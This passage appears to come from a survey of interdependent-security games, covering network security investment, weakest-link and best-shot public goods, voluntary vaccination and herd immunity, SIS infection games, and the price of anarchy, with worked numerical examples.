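In the models so far, a danger can pass from one player to another only once. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, let an infection spread from neighbour to neighbour through a very large random network and found the same division. Their "strong protection" makes a computer immune. The more computers have it, the less it is worth to the next owner, and there is only one equilibrium share of owners who buy it. Their "weak protection" reduces the chance of a direct infection but leaves contagion as likely as before. Depending on its cost, everyone buys it, nobody does, or both outcomes are equilibria.

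Between these extremes, Lelarge and Bolot found that a better product can have fewer buyers. In their example a computer has ten neighbours on average, an outside attack infects 1% of unprotected computers, and an infected computer infects each unprotected neighbour with probability 0.5. By their formulas, a product that stops all outside attacks and halves the chance of infection from each neighbour lowers an owner's risk from 99.3% to 91.6% if nobody else has it, so it is worth 7.7% of the loss L. If nearly everyone else has it, it lowers the risk from 98.9% to 89.3% and is worth 9.6%, so at a price of 5% of L everyone buys it. If it gave complete immunity at the same price, only about five owners in six would buy it, because the rest would be safe enough without it.

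The drop in sales is not a concern, because the perfect product leaves less than 1% of computers infected, while the weaker one leaves about 89% infected if even a few outside attacks still get through.

The example also shows a limit of the rule about e and p. Protection halves the risk from each neighbour, which suggests e = 0.5, far above the p of 0.01, yet choices are complements. The rule assumes that protection blocks a fixed share of the total contagion risk, but here the share varies. A computer with many infected neighbours will probably catch the infection from one of them even if each is only half as dangerous, so protection blocks a small share of the risk when infection is widespread and a larger share as others protect themselves. Discouragement can therefore be strong where contagion is overwhelming, even if direct attacks are rare.

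Leduc and Momot (2015), in *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems*, make the same distinction between total protection, such as vaccines and antivirus software, and self protection, such as two-factor authentication, which requires a code from the user's phone as well as a password. They argue that the code stops a thief from breaking into an email account directly but does nothing if the user opens an infected attachment from a friend. Users' choices would then be complements. This classification is less certain than it looks, though, because a criminal who controls a friend's account can also use it to trick the user into revealing a password, and the code helps against that.

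Leduc and Momot add protection that works only against contagion. Condoms, for example, stop HIV from passing between partners but don't protect against an infected hospital syringe. When other players protect themselves, there is less contagion to prevent, so each player gains less from this kind of protection and the players' choices are substitutes.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

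In the models so far, each player suffers its own loss. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* instead considers a single system that works or fails for everyone. Player *i* chooses an effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and receives vᵢ if the system works. The probability that it works is P(F), where F combines everyone's efforts and each extra unit of F raises P by less than the one before. In the three forms introduced earlier, F is the sum of the efforts (total effort), the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) introduced the last two as alternatives to the usual assumption that contributions to a public good add up.

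Suppose that player A would choose an effort of 10 if acting alone, and player B an effort of 6. If protection depends on the players' total effort, each unit one player supplies is a unit the other doesn't need to supply, so their efforts are substitutes. In the only equilibrium, A supplies all 10 units and B free-rides. The player with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work, even if the other could do it at a lower cost.

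Diminishing returns in P cause the free-riding here. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) instead uses a total-effort game, in which the chance of stopping an attack is the average effort. Its example is a building plan spread across a company's network, which is worth most to a thief who gets all of it. If there are ten players and each player's expected loss from an undefended attack is 200, full effort by one player saves that player 20, whatever the others do. Without the option of insurance, which the game also allows, the players' choices are therefore neither complements nor substitutes. Players still do too little, because each ignores the 180 that its effort saves the others.

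Players' efforts are also substitutes in the best-shot form, where only the largest effort counts. An attacker who wants to cut communications between two points on the internet has to shut down every route between them, so one well-defended route is enough to keep them connected. Research in which success is certain is similar, because once one firm has the answer, the others have no reason to look for it. Varian treats the best-shot form as equivalent to total effort, with A doing all the work, but there may be a second equilibrium. If B supplies 6, A can't raise protection to 10 by adding 4 and would have to supply all 10. If 6 is nearly good enough, A will supply nothing. As with complete protection, the theory then doesn't determine who invests.

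In the weakest-link form, effort beyond the other player's is wasted, so each player matches the other up to the effort it would choose alone. Hirshleifer (1985), a correction to the original article *From weakest-link to best-shot*, redraws the diagram of these responses. Efforts are complements, and any equal pair from 0 to 6 is an equilibrium. A careless player discourages others far more than in the baggage game. In the two-airline example, a careless partner reduces the value of screening by only a tenth, but in the weakest-link form one player who makes no effort makes everyone else's effort worthless.

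Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link form produces a much smaller shortfall in the public good than simple addition does, and the best-shot form a larger one. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. That explanation works only if people expect each other to do their part, since nobody doing anything is also an equilibrium in a weakest-link game. Varian assumes that players will reach the highest equilibrium because they all prefer it, and shows that they do reach it if they act in turn and each can see what the previous player did.

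## Vaccination and epidemics: free-riding when protection is complete

In the examples so far, an unprotected neighbour passes on a fire or a virus with a fixed probability q. In an epidemic, a person's chance of catching the disease depends on how many others have it, and so on how many have been vaccinated. *Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) therefore takes the infection risk from a model of how a disease spreads.

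The reproduction number R0 is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. At R0 = 5, one case leads to five, those five lead to 25, and so on until the disease starts to run out of people to infect.

A population has herd immunity when enough people are immune that each case causes fewer than one new case on average, so the disease dies out even though some people could still catch it. With a perfect vaccine and people who mix evenly, this happens once the immune share passes 1 − 1/R0, which is 80% at R0 = 5.

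### The vaccination game

Each player is a parent who decides whether a newborn child gets a vaccine that protects completely but may have side effects. Let r be the perceived harm from the vaccine divided by the perceived harm from the disease. At r = 0.1, parents think the vaccine a tenth as harmful as an infection. If an infection counts as one unit of harm, vaccinating costs r. Going without costs π(v), the lifetime chance that an unvaccinated person catches the disease when a share v of the population has had the vaccine. A parent vaccinates if

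r < π(v)

The standard endemic model supplies π(v). In this model births balance deaths, people who recover are immune for life, and the number of cases has settled at a steady level. At a steady level each case leads to exactly one new case. It would lead to R0 new cases if everybody were susceptible, so the susceptible share of the population must be 1/R0. Susceptible people die at the same rate as everyone else, so 1/R0 is also the share of each generation that dies without having had either the vaccine or the disease. These people all come from the 1 − v who went unvaccinated. An unvaccinated person therefore escapes infection with probability 1/[R0(1 − v)], and

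π(v) = 1 − 1/[R0(1 − v)]

At R0 = 5, an unvaccinated person's risk of infection is 80% if nobody vaccinates, 60% if half the population does, 20% if 75% does, and zero if 80% does.

If π(v) is above r, more parents vaccinate and the risk falls. If it is below r, fewer do and the risk rises. Coverage settles where the two are equal, at

v* = 1 − 1/[R0(1 − r)]

*The Vaccination Game on Networks* (Tjikundi and Broom, 2025) derives the same expression for a population in which everyone has the same number of contacts. The perfect-vaccine solution in *Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games* (Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues, 2023) also reduces to it.

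| Relative risk of the vaccine (r) | Coverage at R0 = 5 | Coverage at R0 = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.8% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 66.7% |
| Needed for herd immunity | 80.0% | 93.3% |

The shortfall from herd immunity is r/[R0(1 − r)], which is positive whenever r is. At R0 = 15 and r = 0.01 it is less than a tenth of a percentage point, too small to show in the table. Once r reaches 1 − 1/R0, nobody vaccinates, because vaccinating then seems at least as risky as going unvaccinated, even when nobody else is protected.

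### Why the disease survives

At the herd-immunity level an unvaccinated person has no chance of catching the disease, so no self-interested parent will accept even a tiny risk from the vaccine. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* points out that this should hold in principle even for smallpox, which killed a large share of the people who caught it, provided that people think infection unlikely enough. In the endemic model people catch the disease only from others, so the value of protection can fall to zero. Protection always kept some value for the two flat owners, because a fire could start in an owner's own flat.

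In a large population, free-riders end up no better off than people who vaccinate. At r = 0.1, a vaccinated person bears a cost of 0.1, and an unvaccinated person has a 10% chance of an infection that costs 1, so their expected costs are equal. With two neighbours the free-rider did better, but here people keep forgoing vaccination until that advantage is gone.

Tjikundi and Broom liken the decision to a prisoner's dilemma, but the comparison is a little loose, because at R0 = 5 and r = 0.1 vaccinating is the better choice for an individual whenever coverage is below 77.8%. A 2026 review, *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, more accurately says that vaccination can also resemble a coordination game or a volunteer's dilemma, in which somebody has to act but everyone would rather someone else did. The review's formula for the private benefit is doubtful. It multiplies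 the loss from infection by how much one more vaccination lowers the infection risk at the population's level of coverage. In a large population that reduction is almost zero, so nobody would ever vaccinate out of self-interest. In Bauch and Earn's game, the benefit is the person's whole risk of infection, π(v).

The shortfall matters more for some diseases than for others. Ebola is so often fatal that r should be very small, and *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination* (Brettin, Rossi–Goldthorpe and colleagues, 2018) found that selfish choices would leave coverage only negligibly below the level needed for herd immunity. It concluded that eradication is feasible if public education accompanies a voluntary programme. For mpox, *Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak* found that an individual does best to stay unvaccinated if infection costs less than 2.5 times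 as much as the vaccine, and that even when infection costs more than that, voluntary uptake would not substantially reduce cases.

The result rests on four assumptions: a perfect vaccine, purely selfish parents, a population that mixes evenly, and parents who judge the risks correctly.

### Vaccines that sometimes fail

Augsburger and colleagues replaced the perfect vaccine with a "leaky" one, which lowers the rate at which a vaccinated person catches the disease by a fraction e. To eradicate the disease, coverage then has to reach (1 − 1/R0)/e. If e is below 1 − 1/R0, even vaccinating everybody isn't enough.

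A leaky vaccine can also produce more than one equilibrium. Take R0 = 5, a vaccine with e = 0.6, and an infection that costs five times as much as the vaccine, so that r = 0.2. By their formulas:

| | Risk without the vaccine | Risk with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else vaccinates | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 points |
| Everybody else vaccinates | 71.4% | 50.0% | 21.4 points |

The vaccine is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by more than 20 percentage points. Vaccinating is therefore worthwhile if everybody else does it, but not if nobody else does. Uptake climbs towards 100% if coverage is above about 59% and falls to zero if it is below. With a perfect vaccine, the same numbers give a single equilibrium at 75% coverage.

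Partial protection is worth more when infection is less common, as with Lelarge and Bolot's half-effective security product. *The Vaccination Game (2005)* had already reported that an imperfect vaccine may turn strategic substitutes into complements and make the game resemble airline security.

Augsburger and colleagues found that several equilibria can exist only if R0 is above about 2.62. Below that, the simpler model with a perfect vaccine is good enough. Above it, they warn that a population could stop vaccinating entirely if coverage drops below a critical level, and they suggest a mandate to keep coverage above that level.

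### Parents who care about others

Some countries have eliminated diseases without compulsion. Wang, Bauch and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical physics of vaccination* that western countries, including some where vaccination is voluntary, have reached and kept very high coverage against polio and diphtheria. This contradicts the basic game's prediction, and one explanation is that parents aren't purely selfish.

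During a polio outbreak in Israel, infections caused no symptoms, so parents could not judge whether enough children were immune to stop the virus. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* compared several game-theoretic models with a telephone survey of 1,015 parents about the vaccination campaign that began in August 2013. In the model that fitted best, some parents understood that the campaign was meant to protect other people and took this into account when deciding. The survey took place months after the campaign began, so parents may have remembered their motives as nobler than they were.

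Social pressure can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which each choice becomes more attractive as more people make it. If the pressure outweighs the perceived risk of the vaccine, full vaccination becomes stable, because the first parent to refuse would lose more from social disapproval than the child would gain in safety. The same pressure can also keep a population from vaccinating at all, so the outcome may depend on initial coverage. With social pressure included, the model closely matched British whooping cough cases and vaccine coverage from 1967 to 2010, a period that included a scare about the vaccine's safety.

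Even selfish people behave differently if they decide in groups. Balabanova and Duong (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination*, suppose that a share ε of the population changes its choice together. Such a group is large enough to lower its own members' risk of infection, so equilibrium coverage rises with ε. With the infection risk of the standard endemic model, their equation gives a coverage of

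v* = 1 − (1 − ε)/[R0(1 − r)]

Coverage reaches the herd-immunity level when ε equals r. If r = 0.1, for example, self-interest alone would achieve this in a population of ten equal blocs that each made a single decision. Coverage falls short in the basic game because an individual parent is a negligible share of the population.

### Uneven contact

Real people don't meet everyone equally often. Tjikundi and Broom ran the vaccination game on records of who met whom in a Malawian village, a primary school and a conference, and on networks of Facebook users and pages. In the village, where 86 people had about eight contacts each, coverage was higher than in an evenly mixed population when r was below about 0.39 and lower when r was above it. Vaccination stopped at r = 0.59, compared with 0.64 under even mixing. The differences from even mixing were larger in the Facebook networks, where a few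 members have very many links, though a link between two Facebook pages is a poor proxy for contact that could spread an infection.

Uneven contact doesn't remove the obstacle to eradication. In each of these networks, coverage settles where the average risk of infection equals r, so some infection remains as long as r is positive. However, Tjikundi and Broom assume that people know the average risk but not their own, and that everyone vaccinates with the same probability. They leave the case where people with many contacts realise the danger and act on it to later work.

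*Prediction of vaccination coverage level in the heterogeneous mixing population (2024)* lets groups differ in how active they are and how burdensome they find the vaccine. It cites an earlier proof that uneven mixing allows more than one equilibrium, but that vaccination driven by self-interest still falls short of herd immunity.

### Mistaken beliefs and changing behaviour

The game depends on perceived risk, so a false rumour lowers coverage as much as a dangerous vaccine does. Bauch and Earn concluded that a scare tends to cause a larger drop in uptake for diseases that spread more easily, such as measles and whooping cough. The coverage formula gives this result only for severe scares. If r jumps from 0.1 to above 1, coverage falls to zero, a drop of 77.8 percentage points at R0 = 5 and 92.6 at R0 = 15. If r rises only to 0.5, coverage drops by 17.8 points at R0 = 5 but 5.9 at R0 = 15,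 because without much vaccination the more contagious disease would soon infect nearly everybody.

Bauch and Earn also found that coverage is relatively hard to restore after a scare, even if people come to see the vaccine as much safer. A leaky vaccine would make this harder still, since coverage that has fallen below the dividing line won't rise again just because r returns to its old value.

Parents also don't reach an equilibrium immediately. In models that Wang and colleagues review, they copy one another and react to the number of cases they hear about. High coverage makes the disease rare, parents lose interest in vaccinating, cases return, and vaccination recovers, so coverage and infection can rise and fall for decades. Researchers fitted several such models to data on scares over the whooping cough and MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccines. The best fit came from assuming that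 parents both copied each other and responded to the level of disease. For whooping cough, that model predicted well up to ten years ahead.

In another of these models, health authorities also supply information. With enough public effort, coverage settles above the level needed for elimination, because the authorities persuade parents that the danger of the disease stays the same however few cases there are. That isn't true for a selfish parent in a country with no cases, so the disease disappears because parents stop making the calculation that parents make in the basic game.

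### Infections that come back

The vaccination game changes if recovery doesn't bring lasting immunity. *Optimal Vaccination Strategies and Rational Behaviour in Seasonal Epidemics (2015)* extended the game to immunity that wears off and to diseases that spread faster at some times of year. In *Bistability of Evolutionary Stable Vaccination Strategies in the Reinfection SIRI Model*, recovered people can catch the disease again, and the game can have three equilibria, two of them stable, for the same value of r.

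At the extreme there is no immunity at all, and a recovered player is as vulnerable as before. Epidemiologists call this the susceptible-infected-susceptible, or SIS, model. It suits computer viruses, since cleaning a machine doesn't stop it from catching the next one. Omic, Orda and Van Mieghem (2009), in *Protecting Against Network Infections*, built a protection game on it. Each player is a node in a network, such as a computer, and chooses its recovery rate δ, which is higher if the owner scans for viruses more often. If infected neighbours transmit at a rate of 1 per link, the long-run probability that the node is infected is

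y = s/(s + δ)

where s is the sum of its neighbours' infection probabilities, or in other words the average number of infected neighbours. The node's total cost is cδ + y, where c is the price of recovery relative to the harm of being infected all the time.

Suppose first that a node has so many neighbours that it can ignore its own effect on their health. Its cost is then lowest at

δ = √(s/c) − s

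or at zero if this is negative. With c = 0.1:

| Average number of infected neighbours (s) | Best recovery rate (δ) | Probability of infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 6.4 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |

A node spends most when a moderate number of its neighbours are infected. It free-rides when few are infected, and it is discouraged from spending when many are, because it would be reinfected as soon as it recovered.

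With only two nodes, each has to allow for its effect on the other. Omic and colleagues give the first node's infection probability as (1 − δ₁δ₂)/(1 + δ₁), and the best response that follows is

δ₁ = √[(1 + δ₂)/c₁] − 1

This rises with δ₂, so the nodes' choices are complements as long as the infection persists. Once δ₁δ₂ reaches 1, the infection dies out and faster recovery brings no further benefit. The choices then become substitutes, because the faster one node recovers, the slower the other can recover and still keep the infection away.

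If both nodes face a price of 0.8, each chooses a recovery rate of 0.25 and is infected 75% of the time. At 0.6, the rate is 0.67 and the infection probability is 33%. At 0.5 or less, the two nodes eradicate the infection voluntarily. Below 0.5, infinitely many pairs of rates whose product is 1 are equilibria. At a price of 0.4, neither rate can exceed about 1.16 in equilibrium. Omic and colleagues' appendix allows rates up to 1.5, which is too high, because a node with a rate of 1.4 could lower its total cost by cutting the rate to about 1.07 and accepting a small probability of infection.

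Omic and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists for networks of any shape, and found two price thresholds. If c is 1 or more for every node, nobody buys protection and the whole network stays infected. A node always buys some protection if its c is below 1 divided by its number of neighbours. A computer with a hundred connections is therefore guaranteed to buy protection only if the price is below 0.01. The threshold is this low, even though the computer is the most exposed to infection, because it gains very little from each recovery if all its neighbours are infected.

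Two nodes can eradicate an infection, unlike parents deciding about a perfect vaccine, because either node would bring the infection back on itself by relaxing its protection. Each node's influence on its own risk shrinks as the network grows. If every node is linked to every other and ignores its own effect on the rest, the infected share settles at the price c times the number of neighbours, up to 100%. With 100 neighbours and a price of 0.005, half the network is infected at any time. A lower price reduces this share, but no positive price brings it to zero.

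Later SIS games brought back complete protection at a fixed price. In a game by Hayel, Trajanovski and colleagues, a node either pays for antivirus software or bears a cost proportional to its long-run probability of infection. *Decentralized Protection Strategies against SIS Epidemics in Networks*, by Trajanovski, Hayel and colleagues, lets a node choose between full protection at a constant cost and recovery software that it uses once infected. In a large, evenly mixed population, the first of these games reproduces Bauch and Earn's result. If a share v of the nodes buys protection, an unprotected node spends a fraction 1 − 1/[R0(1 − v)] of its time infected, which is also the formula for an unvaccinated person's lifetime risk of infection in the endemic model. Coverage therefore settles at 1 − 1/[R0(1 − c)], where c is the price of the software relative to the cost of permanent infection.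 At R0 = 5 and c = 0.1, 77.8% of nodes buy the software, and the virus keeps circulating among the rest.

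## Underinvestment: equilibrium compared with the best outcome for all

The tables for the airlines and the flats set each equilibrium beside the cheapest outcome for the pair. With any number of players, the best outcome is the list of choices x that makes the total cost as small as possible:

G(x) = Σᵢ [L fᵢ(x) + c xᵢ]

Economists call the best outcome for all the social optimum. Payments between players don't affect the total, G, because one player receives what another pays. A fine or subsidy therefore lowers G only if it changes how much protection people buy. Laszka and colleagues point out that the social optimum need not be fair.

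### Own savings and everyone's savings

Suppose protection is a matter of degree, and each extra unit prevents less loss than the one before. A player keeps buying until the next unit costs as much as it saves that player. In the best outcome, each player keeps buying until the next unit costs as much as it saves everybody. For a player who buys some protection, the two conditions are:

Equilibrium: c = −L ∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ

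Best outcome: c = −L Σⱼ ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ

The term ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ is the change in player j's probability of infection for each extra unit of protection that player i buys. It is negative if protection helps, so the minus sign turns it into a saving. The second sum includes player i's own saving and everyone else's.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, compare the equilibrium with the best outcome for all in a total-effort game. The N players have different unit costs of effort but face the same expected loss, f(X), where X is the sum of their efforts. In equilibrium, as in Varian's version, the rest free-ride on the player with the lowest unit cost, c₁, who stops when one more unit of effort would lower f by c₁. In the best outcome, the same player still makes all the effort but continues until one more unit would lower f by only c₁/N.

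For example, suppose there are ten players, each player's expected loss is f(X) = 1,000 × e^(−X), and the player with the lowest cost of protection pays 100 per unit. In equilibrium, that player supplies 2.3 units, which leaves each player with an expected loss of 100, and the total cost of losses and protection is 1,230. The best outcome has 4.6 units, an expected loss of 10 each, and a total cost of 561.

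The ten players are still much better off than they would be alone. An isolated player paying 100 per unit would buy the same 2.3 units and bear a cost of 330, so ten of them would bear 3,300. Laszka and colleagues report a similar result from a 2003 model by Lawrence Gordon and colleagues, in which two firms share security information. Sharing always lowered the firms' total cost in equilibrium, although it could also lower their security. Players in these models benefit from each other's protection, whereas the airlines are exposed to each other's risks, so an airline with an unscreened partner is worse off than an isolated one.

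### When every player buys too little

Only one of the ten players underinvests in this example, because the other nine should buy nothing even in the best outcome for all. Every player buys too little if the players are identical, each one's protection lowers the others' risk, and returns diminish both when one player raises protection alone and when all raise it together.

If everyone buys the same positive amount of protection in equilibrium, they would all be better off buying slightly more. The reduction in each player's own risk just covers its extra spending, and the others' extra protection reduces its risk further at no cost to it. Because returns diminish, the total cost keeps falling as everyone buys more, until it reaches its minimum at a level of protection above the equilibrium. No unequal arrangement has a lower total cost, because replacing unequal amounts with their average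 never raises the total under these conditions. According to Laszka and colleagues, Rainer Böhme found the same shortfall in a two-player version of the baggage game with continuous spending, whenever there was any interdependence.

The conclusion can fail without these conditions. The two neighbours who could buy complete protection for 240 were identical, but they could only buy full protection or none, and their equilibrium was already the cheapest outcome. In Varian's weakest-link game, a player who raises its effort alone helps nobody, so for any number of identical players the equilibrium with the highest effort is also the best outcome. If players differ, some may buy too much, as the next section explains.

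### The price of anarchy

The usual measure of the shortfall is the price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. Both equal 1 when selfish choices do not raise the total cost above its minimum.

For the two airlines with p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000, the cost to each airline and the two ratios are:

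| Cost of screening | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Best outcome | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 1 | 1 |
| 185 | 280 | 185 | 185 | 1.51 | 1 |
| 210 | 280 | 280 | 210 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 270 | 280 | 280 | 270 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 300 | 280 | 280 | 280 | 1 | 1 |

When screening costs 185, the airlines could reach the best outcome by expecting each other to screen. In the third equilibrium, where each airline screens with probability one in four, each has an expected cost of 260, which is 1.41 times its cost in the best outcome. When screening costs 210, the price of stability is also above 1, so no change in expectations would help.

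The ratio is largest, at 1.56, when screening costs just over 180. When p and q are each one in a million and the loss is $1 billion, the ratio is almost 2 at a screening cost of just over $1,000 a trip, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Adding airlines barely changes the price of anarchy, because it barely changes the loss from contagion. When protection is priced at 185, the price of anarchy falls from 1.51 with two airlines to 1.49 with very many. In the computer network, where one machine can infect all the others, the price of anarchy with fifty machines is 5.4 when protection is priced at 185 and almost 500 when it is priced at 2. At the lower price, it is an equilibrium for everyone to buy protection, which costs each owner 2, and also for nobody to buy it, which costs each owner 995.

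### Bounds on the ratio

The price of anarchy can be bounded without finding the best outcome. Libin Jiang, Venkat Anantharam and Jean Walrand proved a general bound, which Laszka and colleagues set out, for games with continuous spending and diminishing returns. For each player at an equilibrium, the bound uses the total amount that one more unit of that player's protection would save everybody, divided by the cost of that unit. The equilibrium's total cost is at most the best total multiplied by the largest of these ratios, or equals the best total if all the ratios are below 1.

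The bound holds because returns diminish. If no extra unit of protection would save the group more than ten times its price at the equilibrium, later units won't either, so extra spending can't cut the total cost to less than a tenth of its equilibrium level. For a player who already buys some protection, an extra unit saves that player an amount equal to its price, so the ratio of the group's saving to the price is 1 plus the saving to others per unit of money spent.

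In the total-effort example every player saves the same amount from each unit, so the bound is N. The actual ratio is lower, but it also grows with the number of players:

| Number of players | Total effort in equilibrium | Total effort in the best outcome | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 12.9 |

The player who can buy protection most cheaply stops at 2.3 units whether a further unit would benefit one other player or 99 others. A simpler case comes close to the bound. Suppose full protection for ten players costs 100 in total, they can buy any fraction of it, and it would save each of them 99. Nobody buys any, because each unit of money spent would return only 0.99 to the buyer. The group loses 990 when it could have spent 100 to prevent the loss, a ratio of 9.9.

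Jiang and colleagues also applied the bound to two more specific models. In the first, a player's risk depends on a weighted sum of everyone's spending. If ten firms have equal costs, and each firm's risk depends on its own spending with a weight of 1 and on every other firm's with a weight of 0.1, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9.

In the second model, players send each other harmful traffic, and a firewall filters incoming and outgoing traffic equally well. If each pair of players sends equal amounts in both directions and has equal losses, the price of anarchy is at most 2 for any number of players, because each player gets half of the benefit of its own firewall. If one player sends another ten times as much harmful traffic as it receives back, the bound rises to 11. Jiang and colleagues found that better security technology leaves the price of anarchy unchanged in both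 models.

### The inoculation game

Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy (2005) studied how large the ratio can get when a virus spreads through a network. Each of the n players is a node, such as a computer, and either buys complete protection at a price c or goes without. An infection then starts at a random node. If that node is protected, nothing happens. Otherwise the infection spreads to every unprotected node it can reach without passing through a protected one, and each infected node loses L.

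An unprotected node therefore belongs to a group of connected unprotected nodes, and it catches the infection whenever the infection starts anywhere in the group. If the group has k members, the probability is k/n. A player buys protection if

c < L × k/n

where k is the size of the group it would belong to without protection. Choices are strategic substitutes, because each protected node makes the groups around it smaller. As each of the k members of a group expects to lose Lk/n, a group costs Lk²/n in all. Splitting up large groups is therefore very valuable.

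Suppose one hub is linked to 99 outer nodes that have no other links, with L = 1,000 and c = 500. A player buys protection if its group would otherwise have more than 50 members. In one equilibrium, 50 outer nodes buy protection, while the hub and the other 49 do not. The 50 players in the unprotected group each have an expected loss of 500, so none would gain by paying 500 for protection. The total cost is 50,000.

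If only the hub were protected, no infection could spread. The total cost would be the hub's 500 plus an expected loss of 10 for each outer node, or 1,490. If the hub bought protection in the bad equilibrium, the 49 unprotected outer nodes would save 24,010 in total, but the hub would only break even. The players in the bad equilibrium spend fifty times as much on protection as they need to, because they protect outer nodes instead of the hub.

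The shape of the network changes both ratios. For 100 nodes at the same price:

| Network | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Best outcome | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with 99 outer nodes | 50,000 | 1,490 | 1,490 | 33.6 | 1 |
| Ring | 50,000 | 32,870 | 12,300 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

The ring's best outcome has 14 protected nodes spread evenly around it. In equilibrium, at most three nodes buy protection for certain, because three protected nodes split the ring into groups small enough that a fourth node would rather take the risk. The best equilibrium is one in which no node randomizes. No node in the ring can protect everyone as the hub can, so the worst case is milder, but better coordination can't close the gap between equilibrium and the best outcome. More generally in this game, Collins (2011) found that letting players share the cost of protection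 can improve the best equilibrium by a factor of order √n.

Aspnes and colleagues showed that the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the number of nodes, n. DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023), in *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, linked this growth to Δ, the largest number of neighbours that any node has. The price of anarchy is at most of order √(nΔ), and for any Δ some networks reach that order. In the network with a hub, Δ is almost n, so the ratio grows in proportion to n, from 34 with 100 nodes to 334 with 1,000. In a ring, Δ is 2, and the same increase in nodes raises the ratio from 4.1 to 11.7.

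Cheaper protection helps only modestly. For the network with a hub, DiCicco and colleagues proved that at any price c between L/n and L there is an equilibrium in which every player randomizes and the total cost is cn. With 100 nodes, the ratio of this cost to the lowest possible total cost is about 50 at a price of 1,000, 34 at 500 and 9 at 100. If the price stays at any of these fractions of L, the ratio still grows in proportion to n.

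How the infection spreads matters more. Laszka and colleagues report a result by Kumar and colleagues that the ratio is at most Δ + 1 if the infection can travel only one link from where it starts. DiCicco and colleagues also tried a rule under which an infection starts at two nodes and spreads to another node only if two of its neighbours are infected. The ratio for the network with a hub then stays below a constant as n grows, because an outer node has only one neighbour and can't catch the infection from it. But they built other networks in which the ratio still grows in proportion to n.

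Aspnes and colleagues proved that finding the best outcome is NP-hard, so a planner who wanted to impose it would have no known method that solves every large case quickly. They also gave a fast method that finds an outcome whose cost is within a factor of order (log n)² of the lowest possible.

### When planning for the worst beats equilibrium

If players buy too little protection because they count on each other, players who expect no help might do better. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) tested this idea on a small security game in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. People who see the world as zero-sum believe that one person's gain is another's loss. Such a person might always use the maximin rule, choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad.

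Two players share a system that is safe if either player's protective measure works. Each player i chooses the probability xᵢ that its own measure works and pays (c/2)xᵢ², so c now sets how steeply the cost rises with xᵢ. Each gains V if the system is safe, which happens with probability x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

One player's measure makes a difference only if the other's fails, so extra effort by player 1 is worth V(1 − x₂) to that player, and its marginal cost is cx₁. In an equilibrium where both choose the same effort, V(1 − x) = cx, so

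x = V/(V + c)

A player who plans for the worst assumes that the other will do nothing. The condition becomes V = cx, so

x = V/c

or 1 if V is above c. For the best equal effort, count both players' gains. Then 2V(1 − x) = cx, so

x = 2V/(2V + c)

With c = 1,000, the efforts and each player's expected payoff are:

| V | Equilibrium: effort, payoff | Planning for the worst: effort, payoff | Best equal effort: effort, payoff |
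|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.20, 70 | 0.25, 78 | 0.33, 83 |
| 500 | 0.33, 222 | 0.50, 250 | 0.50, 250 |
| 700 | 0.41, 373 | 0.70, 392 | 0.58, 408 |
| 900 | 0.47, 539 | 0.90, 486 | 0.64, 579 |

Two players who both plan for the worst do better than equilibrium players when V/c is below (√17 − 1)/4, or about 0.78. Like equilibrium players, they ignore the benefit of their protection to the other player, which makes them invest less. They also ignore the other player's help, which makes them invest more. At V = 500 the two mistakes cancel exactly. Above 0.78 the second mistake outweighs the first by so much that they do worse than equilibrium players, because they pay for two measures that are each nearly certain to work when one would do.

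Planning for the worst does not maximize a selfish player's payoff. At V = 500, a player whose partner plans for the worst could raise its own payoff from 250 to 281 by cutting its effort from 0.5 to 0.25. The comparison shows only that two cautious players can be better off than two who play an equilibrium.

Equal effort is best for the pair only if V/c is at most one half. Above that, the highest joint payoff comes from one player making full effort and the other none. At V = 900, this gives the pair 1,300 in total, compared with 1,157 from the best equal effort. When V exceeds c, the unequal arrangement is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. The equal-effort equilibrium still exists, but it is worse for the pair.

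### What the ratio leaves out

The price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium, and the bounds in the inoculation game also assume the worst network. Neither measures how likely that equilibrium is. For the two airlines, when protection is priced at 185, the ratio is 1.51 however likely they are to end up unprotected.

The ratio also depends on which costs the total includes. If each of those airlines also bore an expected loss of 1,000 from dangers that no screening could prevent, the ratio would fall to 1.08, even though the airlines would make the same choices and waste the same amount of money.

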